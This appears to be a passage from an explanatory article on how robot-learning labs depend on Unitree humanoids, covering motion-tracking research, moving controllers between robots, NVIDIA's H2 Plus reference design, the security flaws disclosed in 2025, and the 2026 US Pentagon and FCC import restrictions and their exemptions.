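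Zhang and colleagues started from 16,059 recordings and trained policies to reproduce them in simulation. They then made small changes, such as moving a box to the left or deepening a crouch, and kept the variants that the simulated robot could complete. These became the starting points for the next round, while the policy kept training on the growing collection. After five rounds they had about 150 times as many two-handed movements as at the start.

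Continued training was essential. In a separate test without it, the share of attempts that passed fell from 29% in the first round to 0.4% in the second. With training, the share rose from 25% to 73%. The headline success rate is less informative because a movement entered the collection only if the policy had already completed it. On the new two-handed movements, that rate rose from 52% before the five rounds to 98% after them.

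To run the results on a physical G1, the team sent the movements to SONIC, an existing controller that followed them while keeping the robot upright. The G1 pulled a suitcase and, with five-fingered hands attached, carried a tripod. SONIC received no information about the objects, so it could not have reacted if one had slipped.

The team still had to make the ankles of their particular robot 50% stiffer than SONIC's default, and they added one degree to the measured tilt of the pelvis because the robot's sensor was slightly off. But this is far less work than training a controller from scratch. Li and colleagues offer something similar in FRoM-W1, whose deployment software also runs tracking controllers from other groups.

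### Methods that fit one robot

When many labs use the same robot, they can reuse each other's results more easily, but they may end up with methods that work best on that robot. ASAP's ankle correction is specific to the G1's ankles and would be useless on another robot, although another team could repeat the procedure. The BeyondMimic rule is easier to apply to other robots because it takes each motor's inertia and torque limit as inputs. It is unknown whether YAHMP's other findings apply beyond the G1, since Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested only that robot, as they acknowledge.

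In InterMimicGen, Zhang and colleagues made a rare direct comparison by training policies for both the G1 and the K1, a smaller humanoid from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. In simulation, the K1 completed 75.7% of two-handed movements, while a G1 with rigid hands completed 94.4%. For movements that involved sitting, the figures were 75.4% and 82.8%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the K1's body, which has 22 joints to the G1's 29, with four in each arm instead of seven and none at the waist. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from methods developed on the G1.

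One part of InterMimicGen depends on the G1's arms. To create new postures, the program moves the elbow while keeping the palm's position and orientation fixed. This constraint uses six degrees of freedom, so a seven-joint arm has one to spare, while a four-joint arm generally has none. The physical K1 also needed its own balancing policy, which the team trained with Booster's software, whereas the G1 could use SONIC.

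Software is another obstacle to switching robots, because manufacturers use different commands, joint orders and data formats. In *UniCon*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted the lines of code needed to transfer a walking controller written for the H1. Without a common framework, they had to write 507 lines to run it in MuJoCo, 627 to run it on the G1 and 770 to run it on Adam, a humanoid from PNDbotics.

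UniCon puts a common layer between the controller and the robot, so the controller's code doesn't have to change from one robot to another. Each robot still needs its own adapter. Adam's took 394 lines, while the G1's took only 35 because it could build on the H1's. UniCon makes it easier to switch from Unitree to another manufacturer's robots, but switching between Unitree models still takes less work.

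Lin and colleagues have used UniCon on more than 12 robot models from seven manufacturers. Of the 13 legged robots they list as supported, six are Unitree's, including all three quadrupeds. The other seven are humanoids from companies such as Fourier, AgiBot and Booster, so laboratories have alternatives to Unitree.

Robots that share an interface can still behave differently. In one test, a policy that balanced an A1 on two legs in simulation failed on the physical robot, where a calf joint strayed from its simulated path and overheated. The Go2 matched its simulation better under similar settings. Unitree makes both robots, and a laboratory that switches to another manufacturer should expect larger differences.

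### The H2 Plus

In June 2026 NVIDIA chose Unitree's H2 Plus as the body of its first reference humanoid for academic research, a standard combination of hardware and software that laboratories can share. According to NVIDIA (2026), the robot is nearly 6 feet (1.8 metres) tall, weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms) and has 31 degrees of freedom in its body. Its two hands, made by Sharpa, have touch sensors and add 22 degrees of freedom each, for a total of 75. Each arm can carry 7 kilograms, or 15 briefly. The robot has cameras in its head and wrists, and its battery lasts about three hours.

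The onboard computer is NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, and the software is NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T, which covers data collection, simulation, training and deployment. NVIDIA calls the design open and says researchers keep control of their data. The software and models are open, while the body remains a Unitree product. GR00T will also support the G1, so laboratories that already own one can use the same tools.

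Four institutions have agreed to use the design: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab, the Stanford Robotics Center and a robotics laboratory at UC San Diego. Unitree's training software builds on code from the ETH lab.

Unitree (2026) did not give a price in its announcement. Humanoid Guide's directory page *H2 Plus* lists $95,000 but marks the entry "Not Verified". If that price is right, the robot costs about as much as the H1 did in 2023.

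In October, NVIDIA added a second reference humanoid, Agile ONE SN from the Munich company Agile Robots. Rojas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that it is due in early 2027. The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机器人平台 人形机器人参考平台Agile ONE SN明年初上市* (凤凰网, 2026) gives its height as 1.4 metres and its weight as 40 kilograms, much closer to the G1 than to the H2 Plus. It uses the same onboard computer and also has 31 degrees of freedom in its body. NVIDIA says Stanford and ETH Zurich are interested in this robot too.

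NVIDIA and Unitree promised the H2 Plus for late 2026. Delivery to the three American institutions became uncertain in July, when the United States moved to ban imports of new foreign-made humanoids, as reported in AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). By early December, no public report showed that any laboratory had received an H2 Plus, though one could have arrived unannounced.

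## 2025 and 2026: Western labs' dependence and the American restrictions

Research and education accounted for about three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its share prospectus. That figure includes sales to Chinese universities, so it does not measure how much Western laboratories depend on Unitree.

Nobody appears to have published a count of robot-learning papers by robot model, which would answer the second question. The best-known American work on humanoid motion tracking gives a rough indication. HumanPlus, ASAP, BeyondMimic, SONIC and InterMimicGen all came at least partly from American institutions, and all used an H1 or a G1. However, these five prominent projects are not a random sample, and much of the early quadruped research used other robots, such as ANYmal.

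Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the American restrictions. Alden writes that American researchers and startups "overwhelmingly rely" on Unitree because it sells the only humanoids with an open development platform. Alden gives no figures and overstates the explanation, since laboratories also program humanoids from three other Chinese companies, Booster, Fourier and AgiBot.

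### The alternatives

A laboratory that moves to another Chinese manufacturer gives up much of the code written for the G1 and still faces the American restrictions. The restrictions work through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. According to Caixin's *美国以安全为由管控人形机器人进口 FCC已注册型号可继续销售* (2026), Unitree, AgiBot, Leju and X Square Robot had registered some established models with the FCC before the rules changed. Booster is not among the companies it names.

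Researchers have also published designs for humanoids that a laboratory can build itself. Berkeley Humanoid Lite (2025) stands about 0.8 metres tall, uses 3D-printed gearboxes and costs less than $5,000 in parts. Stanford's ToddlerBot (2025) is 0.56 metres tall, weighs 3.4 kilograms and costs about $6,000. Both are cheaper than a G1, and their users can inspect and change everything, including the kinds of software that Unitree keeps closed. But neither could pull a full-sized suitcase or carry a tripod as the G1 did in InterMimicGen, and the laboratory has to build and repair them itself.

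Boston Dynamics sells Spot, but most American humanoids are still not sold to laboratories. The closest European candidate, Agile ONE SN, is not yet available, so its value for research is unproven. Because it is also a new foreign model, American laboratories may find it as hard to buy as a new Unitree robot.

### Security flaws and the question of espionage

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 contained an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot was online. Anyone with the right key could use it to take control of the robot. They found Go1s connected from several universities, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Unitree called this a vulnerability, said that hackers had illegally obtained the key to an outside company's service, and shut the service down. The company said its newer robots were not affected.

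That September they disclosed a different flaw in how the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 set up their wireless connection. Someone nearby could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Unitree replied that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon send out updates.

In the same month, Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reported that a G1 was sending data about its condition, such as battery and joint readings, to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, says in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) that this transmission to servers in China and the Go1 backdoor convinced him that cybersecurity had become a major issue.

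These findings show that outsiders could hijack Unitree robots and that some robots sent data abroad without permission, but not that Unitree or the Chinese government used either route to spy. Manufacturers also build remote access for maintenance and collect status data to diagnose faults. Little's argument for restricting all Chinese brands does not depend on proof of spying, because it is based on the Chinese government's authority over companies in China. Gavin Kenneally, who runs the American quadruped maker Ghost Robotics, says in *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) that "spyware on Chinese robots inside the US is an active fact." His company competes with Unitree, and the 2025 disclosures do not establish his claim.

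The flaws are a problem for a laboratory whether or not they were intentional, because strangers can exploit them too. Keeping the robot off the internet removes much of the risk and is little trouble, since researchers can send commands through an Ethernet cable. This precaution would not have stopped an attacker close enough to use the wireless flaw.

### The Pentagon's list and the bills in Congress

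On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its 1260H list of firms it designates as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* explains that the definition covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as those that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion". A listing is therefore not a finding that a company's products spy on their users.

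The listing restricts the Pentagon but does not stop a university from buying a G1. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew procurement contracts with Unitree. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy goods or services that include Unitree products from other suppliers, with an exception for components.

The restrictions could still affect universities, because American military funders supported most of the early A1 and Go1 research. The restrictions WilmerHale describes apply to procurement contracts. A separate biotechnology law also covers grants and loans, which suggests that Congress names grants when it means to include them. A laboratory with a Pentagon grant can therefore probably still buy a Unitree robot, unless the grant has its own conditions. A laboratory working under a Pentagon contract is at greater risk, because from 2027 research performed on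 a G1 might count as a service that includes a Unitree product.

Congress has considered similar limits specifically for robots. The GUARD Act would prohibit the Pentagon from buying humanoids, but not quadrupeds, made by foreign adversaries, including China. According to Cleary Trade Watch, it is part of the annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July 2026, which still needed the Senate's agreement. A separate bill, the American Security Robotics Act, would apply more widely, to the rest of the federal government and to ground robots in general. Neither bill would prevent a university from buying a Unitree robot with its own money.

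### The Covered List

The FCC's decision of 28 July 2026 affects laboratories more directly. The FCC added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that cannot receive new authorization for sale or import. A group of agencies convened by the White House had determined that such robots threaten national security, and the law requires the FCC to act on such determinations. In the passages quoted in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the agencies warn that foreign powers could take control of the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans, but mention no case in which either happened.

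The category covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. Fixed robot arms are exempt. The rule applies to allied countries as well as China. To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

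For an American laboratory, the new rules work out as follows:

| What the laboratory wants to do | Position since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use a robot it already owns | No change |
| Buy a model that the FCC had already authorized | Allowed |
| Install the manufacturer's software and firmware updates | Allowed until at least 1 January 2029 |
| Buy an authorized model whose hardware has changed | Needs a waiver or a Conditional Approval |
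| Buy a new foreign-produced model | Needs a Conditional Approval |

The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) permits the updates. Without it, the listing would have blocked even security patches for robots already in use, including any for flaws like those disclosed in 2025.

For now, the American restrictions do not affect Unitree's most common research robots. TMTPost's *宇树科技：FCC相关禁令不会影响公司现有主要产品* reports that, in a prospectus updated on 31 July, Unitree listed the G1, H2, R1, Go2, B2 and A2 among the models with FCC authorization. The company also warned investors that it might be unable to sell future models in the United States.

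The H2 Plus is not on that list, but the list is incomplete, so Unitree may still have had authorization for the robot. It is also unclear whether the H2's authorization could cover a version with different hands and a different computer, or whether the FCC would treat those as prohibited hardware changes. The three American institutions that agreed to use the H2 Plus therefore can't be sure they can buy it normally. ETH Zurich, the fourth institution, is outside the FCC's jurisdiction. It is likewise unclear whether the G1's authorization could cover the G1+, which has different hardware.

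Existing authorizations may not be permanent either. A week before the robot listing, the FCC proposed to stop imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already authorized. It could do the same for robots but has not proposed to.

### Exceptions that a laboratory might use

A Conditional Approval exempts a model or group of models from the Covered List. For robots, only the Pentagon can grant one. The manufacturer has to disclose its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan for making the product in the United States. Unitree would have to apply to the department that had just designated it a Chinese military company, so an approval looks unlikely.

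The other main exception concerns robots that the FCC has never authorized. Its import rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow up to 4,000 units of each model for testing, product development or judging whether a product is suitable for marketing, provided nobody offers them for sale. Alden relies on this rule to argue that American researchers will be able to keep training policies on new Chinese robots.

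The exception is weaker than Alden suggests. It permits testing only for compliance with FCC rules, so a university testing a walking policy would probably have to describe its work as product development. The ban on offering the robots for sale also makes it doubtful that an American distributor could stock a new Unitree model for universities.

The FCC regards the rule as a loophole when importers use it for equipment on the Covered List. It proposed cutting the limit for such equipment from 4,000 units to 40, unless the head of its engineering office approves more, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted six days before the robot listing. The proposal would also let companies import covered equipment to develop products exclusively for the US government.

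Forty robots of one model would be plenty for most university laboratories. The lower limit would matter more to a company that collects training data with hundreds of robots.

A lab that is allowed to import a robot may still not be allowed to operate it. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), notes that a separate rule generally prohibits operating radio devices without FCC authorization, with limited exceptions. It advises research organisations to consult a lawyer about both rules. A large company has lawyers for this, but a doctoral student who wants one robot may buy an older model instead.

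A third exception allows an individual to import up to three devices of certain kinds for personal use. The FCC has proposed defining "personal use" to include non-commercial use by non-profit organisations, which could help universities. In the same document, it also asks whether to abolish the exception for equipment on the Covered List.

Building a robot avoids the import ban on finished machines, but the legal status of a home-built robot is not entirely clear. Even ToddlerBot is above the weight limit, and a robot assembled in California from mostly foreign motors could fail the domestic-content test. FCC rules normally require no authorization for up to five home-built devices if they are for personal use, are not marketed, and are not built from a kit. Whether a university's robots qualify may depend on the same definition of "personal use".

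### Since August

The FCC's July decision also covered foreign-made power inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. This could have made robots harder to build, because the electronics that drive a robot's joints do something similar. On 20 August the FCC narrowed the category to inverters designed to work alongside the public electricity grid, which excludes ordinary motor drivers.

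The first Conditional Approvals for robots came on 9 September. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* reports that they went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. They show that a foreign manufacturer can get approval, but they are a poor guide to how the Pentagon would treat a Chinese humanoid.

In October the FCC for the first time allowed hardware changes to a robot that it had authorized before the listing. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* takes this as a sign that the agency will consider more waivers while it works on permanent rules. Manufacturers often have to replace a chip or motor that a supplier has stopped making. Without a waiver, even such a small change to a robot like the G1 could prevent American sales of the revised version.

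The European Union does not appear to have a comparable ban on foreign robots. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products from any country, and most of these requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. This addresses the kind of flaw found in 2025 and does not prevent European laboratories from buying new Unitree models.

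### Will the restrictions slow research or produce an American alternative?

Alden argues that an American company cannot sensibly invest in a cheap, open humanoid while it competes with subsidised Chinese production and Shenzhen's dense network of suppliers. In Alden's view, closing the commercial market to new Chinese models would create demand for an "American Unitree", and acting now would cost less than replacing millions of foreign robots later. Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes industrial robots in New York, supports the ban for similar reasons and says he lobbied for it.

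Critics doubt that protection will be enough. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant quoted by Demaitre, expects the ban to cut researchers off from future low-cost robots before comparable Western ones exist. He compares it with the restrictions on Chinese drones. After years of those restrictions, the United States still has no competitive mass-market drone maker, and Skydio, the leading American candidate, left the consumer market in 2023. Stieler also notes that China produces more than 90% of the rare-earth permanent magnets used in motors, so an American robot maker could still depend on Chinese suppliers.

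Alden accepts that American manufacturers may struggle at first to buy 65% of their components at home, and proposes that the Pentagon give them Conditional Approvals if they assemble robots in the United States, buy parts from secure allied suppliers and have a credible plan to switch to domestic suppliers. That would make it easier to start a company but would not by itself bring prices down to Unitree's.

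Alden says that researchers account for most American demand for foreign humanoids, and that the ban will have little effect on their purchases of the next Unitree models. If both claims are right, the ban protects American manufacturers only in the smaller part of today's market. Alden favours the 40-unit limit partly because it would push more buyers towards American robots, but most university laboratories would stay below it. The ban can't do much to force researchers to buy American while also preserving their access to foreign robots. Alden's argument therefore depends on commercial demand growing quickly.

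Koetsier cites research by the robotics software company OpenMind suggesting that the restrictions could triple prices, from $50,000 to $150,000 for one robot. The market researcher IDC expects American humanoid volumes to be down 41% by 2027 and 58% by 2030. Both forecasts concern the wider market, and laboratories can still buy a G1. Tariffs could raise the G1's price sooner. Demaitre reports that the Commerce Department was considering them for imported robotics, and they could apply to models that the FCC has already authorized.

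Chinese analysts quoted in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, also predict that American research will slow. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Stieler reaches a similar conclusion without Chinese state media's motive.

How soon the restrictions affect researchers depends on how quickly current robots become outdated. Unitree moved from the A1 to the Go1 and then to the Go2 between 2020 and 2023. If it replaces the G1 at a similar pace, European and Asian laboratories will be able to order the successor normally, but American laboratories will need an exemption to reproduce those laboratories' results on the same machine.
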